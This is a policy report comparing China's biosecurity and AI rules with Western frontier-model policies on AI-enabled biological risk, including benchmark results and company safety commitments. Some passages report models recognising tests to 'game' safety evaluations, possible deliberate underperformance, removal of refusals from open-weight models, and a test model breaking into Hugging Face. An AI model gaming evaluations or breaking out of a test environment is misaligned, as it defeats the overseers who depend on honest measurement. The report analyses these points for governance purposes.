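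Gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order, is one point where a digital design becomes physical. Suppliers can compare orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customers are. The Biosecurity Law counts the synthesis of organisms as biotechnology research, but no article requires suppliers to make these checks. Two large Chinese suppliers, GenScript and BGI, belong to an international consortium whose members promise to screen orders.

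A March 2022 customs notice, issued under the Biosecurity Law and the quarantine law, lists DNA and other nucleic acids for medical or scientific use among the "special articles" subject to health inspection at the border. But these categories are based on the type of material, so a harmless gene and a dangerous one could have the same customs code.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Tianjin Guidelines

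China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The treaty had 188 member states after two more joined in 2024, according to *Biological weapons and security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It has no inspectors. China has long argued for a legally binding verification system, which the United States rejected in 2001. China has also pressed the United States to explain its military biological laboratories.

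The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to ban biological weapons on its own territory, which Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law does for China. China has also promoted voluntary standards for scientists, including the 2021 Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The guidelines grew out of a proposal by China and Pakistan for a code of conduct under the convention. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them with scientists from 20 countries.

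The guidelines' ten principles range from ethics and training to international cooperation. Under them, scientists and funders should consider possible misuse at every stage of research and weigh benefits against harm when they publish. The advice on publishing is more relevant to AI than much of the Biosecurity Law, because releasing a biological AI model is a form of publication. However, the guidelines have no legal force, and a software engineer training such a model may not realise that a code for biologists applies.

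### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a registered Chinese chatbot accurately tells a user how to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen. Some models can come close to this. In the Tsinghua report on AI misuse, Xiao Qian describes a test by the research organisation RAND in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on producing a live virus from commercially made DNA.

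The CAC would be the main regulator. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter. If a user is doing something illegal, the provider must warn or suspend the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The police would take over if they suspected a planned attack. The Counter-Terrorism Law also requires internet companies to stop the spread of terrorist content and report it. If a provider ignored an order to fix its safeguards and serious harm followed, the Criminal Law could apply to the company and its managers.

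Whether the provider also violated Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law depends on the meaning of "assist". The phrase "in any way" favours a broad reading, in which useful instructions count as assistance whether they come from a person or a machine. But the article lists assisting next to inciting and financing, which people normally do on purpose, and under Chinese criminal law accomplices must share an intention to commit the crime. A company would therefore probably not be liable for a dangerous answer from its model that nobody there knew about, but its defence would be weaker if it learned of repeated dangerous answers and kept the service running.

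The Biosecurity Law's one rule specifically about information, Article 17, bans making up or spreading false biosecurity information, and police can punish people who do so. Because the rule covers only false information, it would not apply to a chatbot that correctly explained how to cause an outbreak.

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, lists the Biosecurity Law among the laws China uses to address AI misuse by non-state actors. Li's chapter in the Tsinghua report names the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security among the authorities that enforce these laws. Its enforcement examples are CAC campaigns on platform algorithms and AI abuse, and its company examples cover illegal apps, false information, labelling, and medical and financial advice. None involves biology, which suggests that the Biosecurity Law's role in regulating chatbots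 is still mostly theoretical.

### A biological design model that anyone can download

If a Chinese institute releases a model that proposes new protein or virus sequences but offers no online service, the CAC's filing procedure does not apply.

The institute's work might count as biotechnology research under the Biosecurity Law. Article 85 defines this as using scientific and engineering principles to understand, modify, synthesise or use organisms. A model that learns from genomes arguably helps people understand organisms, and one that designs proteins helps people modify them. If so, the institute would have to classify its project's risk, and get approval or make a filing if that risk were medium or high. The Ministry of Science and Technology would be the obvious authority, together with the health and agriculture ministries.

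The rest of the law fits this reading less well. The duties in the chapter on biotechnology, such as tracing equipment and preparing for biological accidents, mostly suit laboratories. A model's parameters are not a "biological factor", which Article 85 limits to organisms, toxins and other biologically active substances. The ministries could settle the matter by adding certain models to the research directories under Article 36 or to the list of weapons-related technologies under Article 62. They could also use the security review in Article 20, which would not require a new list.

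Export control is the most direct route, and the Ministry of Commerce would be in charge. A free download that foreigners can use could count as a donation or another kind of transfer. But a licence application must name the end users and their purposes, which the institute could not do. Customs officers, who check licences for physical goods, would never see the download.

Many countries exempt published information from export controls to avoid interfering with ordinary science. If the ministry did the same, the institute could argue that a freely available model is public knowledge. The ministry could reply that publishing it was itself the export. Concordia AI did not expect the new export controls of October 2026 to end open-weight releases.

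Even a strict licence requirement would not stop the institute from giving the model to a Chinese user, because export controls cover only transfers abroad and to foreigners. Similarly, Article 57 of the Biosecurity Law requires an organisation to report to the authorities before giving foreign organisations access to data on Chinese human genetic resources. An institute would therefore have clearer duties when publishing Chinese patients' genomes than when publishing a tool for redesigning a virus.

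### A laboratory that uses AI in controlled research

The Biosecurity Law applies fully when a high-security laboratory uses an AI system to plan experiments on a dangerous virus. China grades pathogen laboratories from level 1 to level 4, and Article 45 requires each experiment to take place at the right level. Article 46 requires high-level laboratories to get approval from the provincial or national health or agriculture authority for work on highly pathogenic microbes, and to report on the experiments. The health authority normally handles human diseases, and the agriculture authority handles animal diseases.

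Using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility. Article 48 holds a laboratory's director and the legal representative of its parent organisation responsible for the laboratory's biosecurity, and no provision excuses them if an AI system suggested the experiment. Police supervise the security of high-level laboratories, and the director must approve everyone who enters.

Article 46 may also cover pathogens that an AI system designs. It prohibits unapproved experiments on any pathogen that has not yet been found in China or that the country has declared eradicated. Read literally, this wording covers a virus that has never existed anywhere, though legislators probably meant foreign diseases and old ones such as smallpox.

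The controls are weaker before an experiment begins. A researcher could ask a model for hundreds of altered viral sequences and rank them by how easily they might spread, without handling a pathogen. Article 46's approval procedure would apply only when someone wanted to make or test one of them. If an AI system changed the plan during an approved project, Article 37 would require the researchers to notice that the risk had changed, but no article requires them to check the AI system itself. A researcher who entered classified laboratory data into a public chatbot could break state secrecy rules, which Article 86 applies to classified biosecurity information. Military laboratories follow separate rules from the Central Military Commission under Article 87.

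### Where the two sets of rules leave a gap

| | Chatbot that gives dangerous advice | Downloadable biological design model | Laboratory that uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant rules | Interim Measures; Article 61 if the provider knowingly helps | Export controls; possibly Articles 20, 36 to 38 and 62 | Articles 36 to 38 and 42 to 50 |
| Main authority | CAC, and police if the user plans an attack | Ministry of Commerce, possibly with the science ministry | Health or agriculture authority |
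| What the authority can control | The service, its answers and its users' accounts | Transfers to foreign users | The organisation, its staff, pathogens and facilities |
| Main gap | No required test of biological risk | Users inside China, and unknown users everywhere | Design work before the experiment, and the AI system itself |

China's biosecurity law governs people, materials and laboratories, while its AI rules govern content and the services that produce it. Control is weakest over the biological abilities a model can give people, particularly when nobody offers the model as a service.

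This division can reasonably be defended. China already restricts who can obtain pathogens and equipment, and strengthening those controls would protect against every source of dangerous knowledge, including textbooks and experienced colleagues. This approach would also avoid asking the CAC to judge virology. Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a related argument in the Tsinghua report, that AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only in combination with weak laboratory supervision, materials obtainable across borders, and practical know-how circulating online.

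But by the same argument, Chinese controls on materials are not enough for a model that people use worldwide. People can download it in countries where laboratories are poorly supervised. Controls on materials also depend heavily on lists, and an AI system could help someone find an unlisted organism or design a new one. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, adds in the same report that nuclear non-proliferation worked partly because governments could restrict scarce materials, whereas AI models are easy to copy and mostly in civilian hands.

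### Proposals that would join them

Some Chinese scholars have begun to suggest rules for AI models themselves. Xiao recommends that developers base release decisions on a model's capabilities. General reasoning or coding help could be open to everyone, while models with demonstrated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities would have restricted release. Xiao also wants biosecurity experts to help test open-weight models before publication. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further and proposes an international convention with minimum standards for the safety review of open-source models, based on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer.

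Legal scholars of biology have concentrated on technologies other than AI. Huo, Wang and Li (2025), writing in a Chinese journal of pathogen biology, argued that the amended Biosecurity Law lags behind gene editing and synthetic biology, especially in how it assesses risks. They proposed a system for adjusting the law as technology changes. The article's summary does not mention AI, but a faster way of updating the rules would also help with AI.

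The Biosecurity Law is not among the 34 bills listed for deliberation in the Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan, or among the projects for later study. The plan leaves room for additional bills on national security. In the meantime, the ministries could close part of the gap on AI models without a new law, because the Biosecurity Law already lets them add technologies to its lists, write new standards and review risky projects. They would need the CAC's knowledge of AI companies and the health and science ministries' knowledge of pathogens.

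## Do Chinese laboratories measure biological risk in their models?

Some Chinese researchers test AI models for biological risk, although no Chinese law or standard requires it. The most detailed public results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute that tested 18 Chinese and Western models in 2025. Its researchers could not rule out that most of the models had reached an early-warning level for biological and chemical risk. Companies publish much less about their own models, though Tencent released the results of outside tests for extreme risks with its Hy4 model in November 2026.

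### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 as a voluntary guide for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It is separate from TC260's Framework, although Zhou Bowen leads both the laboratory and TC260's working group on AI security. It focuses on severe harms, such as biological attacks and AI systems escaping human control, and leaves out most of the content problems that dominate Chinese AI rules.

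The guide relies on two kinds of limit. A red line marks an outcome that no one should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching a red line. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to the diagonal on a graph where safety and capability rise at the same rate. The paper presents the yellow line as an extension of safety policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, and models above it would need much stricter assurance.

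The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release until the risk falls.

To place a model in a zone, evaluators consider who might misuse it, in what conditions, and what the model can do for them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this method to biology. It covers four kinds of user, from novices with basic equipment at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers and good laboratories. It also sets out three threat scenarios:

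- AI makes it easier to obtain and spread a known biological agent.
- AI helps someone make an existing agent more harmful.
- AI speeds up the development of a new agent.

The evaluators then ask how a language model could help at each of six stages, from the first idea to the aftermath of an attack.

This is considerably more precise than the weapons items in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of TC260's Framework, which did not link types of user to types of help. Drawing on expert opinion, the laboratory's researchers expect help with failed experiments to give significant uplift to novices, skilled individuals and small groups. They expect advanced scientific knowledge to give considerable uplift to people who already have training, but only moderate uplift to novices.

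### Which models and which tests

The researchers tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were open-weight Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The others came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

The researchers used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that can be put to any model, to measure laboratory troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge. BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA test whether a model can find and correct problems in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, while BioLP-Bench requires the model to identify the mistake itself. WMDP-Biology uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and its creators removed the most sensitive material before releasing it. The researchers also tested whether models could predict which proteins are toxic.

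Two more benchmarks measure refusals. HarmfulQA contains openly dangerous questions, and SOSBench contains more elaborate requests that a model should also decline. The table gives the results in percent for some of the models, with the Chinese models first.

| | BioLP-Bench (correct) | ProtocolQA (correct) | WMDP-Biology (correct) | SOSBench-Biology (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | – |
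| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 12.8 |
| Alibaba Qwen-3-32b, reasoning mode | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 19.0 |
| Alibaba QwQ-32b | 21.6 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 17.8 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 95.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 74.8 |

The Chinese models did almost as well as the Western ones on hazardous knowledge. Every model beat the human baseline, including an Alibaba model with only 7 billion parameters. But that baseline is weak, because it comes from two experts who worked without outside resources.

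The results on laboratory problems were more mixed. DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the experts on ProtocolQA, the best score of any model, but got only about half the expert score on BioLP-Bench. Part of the gap may be due to format, since ProtocolQA is multiple choice and a model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list without being able to find the fault unaided. R1 also did far better on ProtocolQA than V3, DeepSeek's standard model of similar size, but the two were nearly equal on WMDP-Biology, so reasoning ability seems to have mattered more than stored knowledge for practical problems.

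The models differed most in their refusals. On SOSBench-Biology, the eight Chinese models refused between 12.8% and 50.4% of the requests, while the closed Western models refused between 56.0% and 95.6%. The open-weight model from the French company Mistral also refused few requests (18.0%). Reasoning had no consistent effect on refusals. Qwen-3-32b refused 79.1% of the openly dangerous questions in HarmfulQA with its reasoning mode off and only 35.7% with it on, but the reasoning model R1 refused more than the non-reasoning V3.

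A chatbot with refusal rates this low on biology could still pass China's filing test.

### How the scores became a verdict

The researchers turned the results into safety scores, where a higher score means a safer model. For laboratory problems, the score is a model's average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. Human experts had error rates of 61.6% and 21.0% on these tests, and the researchers set the yellow line at the average, 41.3%. A model crosses the line if its error rate is lower. The closest model was o4-mini at about 45%, and R1 scored about 51%. The researchers therefore put this ability in the green zone, but warned that models might have crossed the line if testers had tried harder to draw out their best performance.

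The score for hazardous knowledge is the average of a model's error rates on WMDP-Biology and toxicity prediction and its refusal rates on HarmfulQA and SOSBench. The researchers set the yellow line at 55%, based on the experts' WMDP result, an assumed expert score of 80% on toxicity prediction, and a minimum refusal rate of 80% on each of the other two tests. Applying the formula to the published results gives R1 a score of about 40% and Qwen-3-32b, in reasoning mode, about 21%. All eight Chinese models and most of the Western ones score below the line, which indicates higher risk.

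The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk, and they said firmer claims would need detailed study of the threats. They concluded that no model had crossed a red line. In biology, however, they proposed numerical thresholds only for the yellow lines, so a model's scores don't show how far it is from the red line.

Combining knowledge and refusals in one score is a problem for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals after downloading the model. Refusals make up most of R1's 40%, and its score would drop to about 6% if it refused nothing.

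The result also had no direct consequences. Models in the yellow zone are supposed to have a controlled release, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published all eight for anyone to download, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has no authority over either company.

### Do the scores show real danger?

The laboratory's researchers acknowledge that benchmarks are a poor substitute for measuring uplift. They cite earlier studies in which models that correctly answered 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

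The knowledge tests are also now too easy to show differences between leading models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* found that these models score close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If a Chinese developer reported a high WMDP score in 2026, it would therefore reveal little about the model. A low score would be more informative, because it might show that filtering the training data had worked.

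Other weaknesses could make the tests understate the danger. The researchers asked questions directly and did not try persistently to get around safeguards, as a hostile user might. They also did not test models working with specialised biological tools, or agents that carry out research on their own. Both could matter more than a chatbot's answers, but suitable standard tests did not exist for either.

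Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that a weapon-maker needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work, which a text model can't easily pass on. Many analysts hold this view, and it is the main reason for thinking that high scores are harmless. Brent and McKelvey warn that relying on it may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult laboratory work, but it is only one case, and growing a pathogen takes different skills from chemistry.

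The laboratory replies that benchmarks are only a first filter. They are cheap enough to run on every new model, and a developer can use a worrying result to decide when to pay for a more thorough study of uplift. This is reasonable if someone does the second study. The laboratory's 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), re-examined cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology, so the doubt from 2025 remained.

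### Who does the testing

The common criticism that AI developers test their own models applies only partly here. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops language models but included none of them among the 18. It had no obvious reason to favor DeepSeek or Alibaba, and its results for their models were unflattering. However, it helped write the guide, chose the tests and proposed the thresholds, which an independent team might have set differently.

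Concordia AI, which does not build models, offers a second source. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced a platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It says it started the project because developers' self-assessments follow no common standard and lack independent checks, and because one-off outside tests cannot show whether risks are rising.

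Concordia AI's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published that May, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is encouraging for biology because those safeguards include refusals, which were weak in the 2025 results. But the trend covers misuse in general and developers from several countries, so it does not show how much the Chinese models improved on pathogens. Concordia AI also co-wrote the Shanghai guide, so its monitoring is independent of the companies but not of the guide's approach.

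Models can also distort the measurement if they recognise that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test might refuse dangerous requests more often than it would in ordinary use, so some of the apparent improvement in safeguards could come from test awareness. The effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test is probably smaller, unless the model deliberately gives wrong answers.

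### Tests from outside China

Foreign governments can test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' permission. They can first remove a model's safeguards to see what capabilities a hostile user would have.

In July 2026, a joint British and American study examined the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. This result is weak evidence about biology, because a Chinese model can lag well behind in hacking and be close to the leaders in biology. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about three times as high as DeepSeek-R1 on autonomous cyberattacks, but R1 was slightly ahead on the biology benchmark ProtocolQA and almost level on WMDP-Biology.

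A more worrying result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder benchmark of practical laboratory work, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% against a human average of 22.6%. Epoch AI names this test as an exception to the general saturation of benchmarks, so R1's score on it is more informative than its WMDP score. The figures appear in *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which the Chinese website Huxiu published in translation. Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers did not have access to the test, whose questions are private, and listed its absence as a limitation of their work.

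The think tank argues that Chinese AI threatens American national security and wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. In an introduction, the Chinese translator calls this hawkish and urges readers to be critical. The dispute is about what governments should do about Chinese models and does not undermine the score. However, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the virology test, says in its *2025 in Review* that it is still an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

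### What companies have promised

Chinese companies have made safety promises both at home and abroad, and neither set commits them clearly to biological testing.

Chinese companies made their domestic promises in the AI Safety Commitments, which the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, published in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, drafted the commitments and counts 22 signatories in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026). They cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. A company could test for biological risk under several of these headings, but none of them mentions weapons.

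In July 2025, 18 of the companies disclosed 43 examples of what they had done, covering topics such as safety team structure, simulated attack methods and emergency plans. These disclosures are useful, but they describe procedures. A reader can learn that a company attacks its own models without learning whether the attacks included questions about pathogens or what the models produced in response.

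CAICT's examples suggest that Chinese companies pay less attention to biological risks. It cites Alibaba as a company that has set clear limits, and Alibaba's compliance points are personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. It cites OpenAI as a company that has defined its tolerance of frontier risks, including biological ones. CAICT also says that companies would struggle to assess the impact of their systems in cases such as AI's use in biochemical weapons, because the probability is hard to calculate. That is true, but a developer can measure a model's abilities and refusals without knowing the probability of an attack.

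CAICT works with more than 30 organisations to run a safety benchmark of over a million test items. The original version covered legal limits, data security and social ethics, and a 2025 revision added frontier risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported CAICT's view that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The new category could narrow this difference if it includes biology.

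At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below those thresholds. CAICT counted 20 signatories by September 2025, three of them Chinese. Zhipu signed at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

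In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve companies that had published such policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. The three Chinese signatories had therefore not published a policy that METR counted, although the deadline had passed that February. They may have had internal rules, and the Shanghai guide gave them a template, but outsiders could not check unpublished thresholds.

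### What companies disclose

Developers also rarely publish safety reports when they release models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report. The column gives the figure as background to recent changes in China, so these seem to be Chinese releases. Many were probably small or specialised models that pose little biological risk, so the rate may be higher for the most capable models.

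Thorbecke argues that Chinese companies have become more serious about safety in recent weeks, and lists steps by five of them.

| Company and model | Reported step | Is biology a stated concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hy4 | 81-page system card with independent tests of frontier risks | Yes, along with cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Outside assessment of whether the system could escape human control | No |
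| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced cyberattack abilities | No |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Security reviews before a staged release of the weights | Not specified |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | New guardrails, with a more powerful version kept closed | Not specified |

According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card, a developer's public account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. This partly answers the criticism that developers evaluate their own models, although a developer that commissions a test usually decides what to publish.

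Tencent (2026) said in its launch announcement that it would release Hy4's weights and system cards within days, with a focus on "cybersecurity and biological safety". Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. But leaving out cybersecurity material would not remove a model's knowledge of pathogens. To remove that knowledge, Tencent would also have to filter biological texts, as version 1.0 of the Framework asked.

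## How does the Chinese approach differ from Western frontier-model rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds for biological weapons, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. No official Chinese document contains such a threshold. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to write policies on such risks and follow them, but the developers set the thresholds themselves. Unlike California's regulator, China's can keep a chatbot off the market, but the test it uses does not cover weapons.

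### The laboratories' thresholds

The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in force since July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three are voluntary policies that the companies wrote for themselves. Each has two levels relevant to biology.

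| Threshold | What the model can do | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated | Filters on requests and answers, exemptions only for trusted users, constant attempts to break the safeguards, security against theft |
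| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons with catastrophic potential | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| OpenAI, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats" | "tools available in 2021" | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
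| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention" when connected to equipment | Not stated | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Give "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | No generative AI | Safeguards, and an internal review of the remaining risk before outside release |
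| Google DeepMind, critical level | Give the same actors uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | The same, plus a safety case (a structured argument that release is safe) and stronger protection of the model's weights |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds cover people with modest training who make a known weapon, and their higher thresholds mainly cover skilled people who make a new one. Anthropic's example for the higher threshold is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates that would normally need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Google DeepMind's two levels assume the same user and differ only in the scale of the harm.

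Western developers have partly abandoned the practice of grouping chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together. Anthropic's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI has moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, and it also uses biological tests to judge chemical risk, because a biological attack could do more damage. Google DeepMind still has one threshold for all four. TC260, by contrast, put biological weapons and missiles under a single heading in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of China's Framework.

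A fixed baseline matters because models improve in steps. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and each new model adds five percentage points. After six models, 40% would succeed, four times as many as in 2021, but a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would have found a modest gain every time.

Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline for its thresholds, but when it judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. A Chinese open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove could therefore lead Google DeepMind to decide that its own model needs less protection.

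OpenAI is revising its policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had also found that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company still uses the old High and Critical levels for biology, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on the biological tests for each.

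### Biology functions behind a gate

These policies have led companies to withhold some biological abilities from the general public. OpenAI offers a specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, through what it calls trusted access. In May 2026, it extended that access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the newest version, includes tests on laboratory troubleshooting and virology and lists trust-based access among the safeguards.

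According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Approved vaccine laboratories can therefore avoid restrictions meant for terrorists. But Anthropic must judge who is trustworthy, and someone with a genuine institutional post could still misuse the access.

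### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet those duties. Every signatory with such a model must assess four specified risks. One is that the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by increasing the impact they could achieve. The Code covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it.

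Under the Code, a signatory defines its own risk tiers, tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must add safeguards or hold back the model. It must also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches the Act's duties on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

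California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so under the law is by providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. Information does not count if it is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the definition includes a rough test of uplift.

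SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to obtain permission for a release, even if their own tests show a catastrophic risk.

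Companies are adapting their voluntary policies to these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. The document covers CBRN, and OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as the document's foundation.

US federal practice is looser. Since President Trump revoked the Biden order, whose wording resembles version 1.0 of China's Framework, the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under agreements with their developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for testing frontier models for national-security risks, including biological ones. It also proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers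 that screen their orders. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so the future of laws like California's is somewhat uncertain.

### The two systems point by point

The Chinese column below covers the official documents, because the Shanghai guide with its yellow and red lines binds nobody.

| | China: Framework and filing standard | Laboratories' policies | EU Code and SB 53 |
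|---|---|---|---|
| Feared user | Non-experts in 1.0; extremists and terrorists in 2.0 | People with basic training, then well-resourced teams or experts | "Malicious actors" in the Code; anyone in SB 53 |
| Baseline for uplift | None | Tools of 2021, no generative AI, or the AI models of 2023 | In SB 53, similar information from sources other than AI models |
| Evidence | Share of acceptable answers across 31 risks, none of them weapons | Tests of biological ability, plus expert judgement | The developer's own tests and analysis |
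| Trigger | Launch of a public service that can influence opinion | The company's finding that a model has reached a threshold | Computing power used in training; in California, also revenue |
| Safeguard | Refusals, keyword filters, suspension of users | Biology filters, vetted access, protection of weights, a halt at OpenAI's Critical level | Whatever the developer's policy promises, if adequate |
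| Who checks | The provider, then the CAC | The company, with outside testers it invites | The AI Office in the EU; California's attorney general after a violation |
| What becomes public | The standard and the names of filed services | Policies, risk reports and system cards, with some passages removed | The developer's policy and summaries of its assessments |

China's evidence is easier to check. A second team could repeat the filing test and see whether 90% of the answers were acceptable, but that figure doesn't measure biological risk. Western companies do assess biological risk, but outsiders can't easily reproduce their judgements. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

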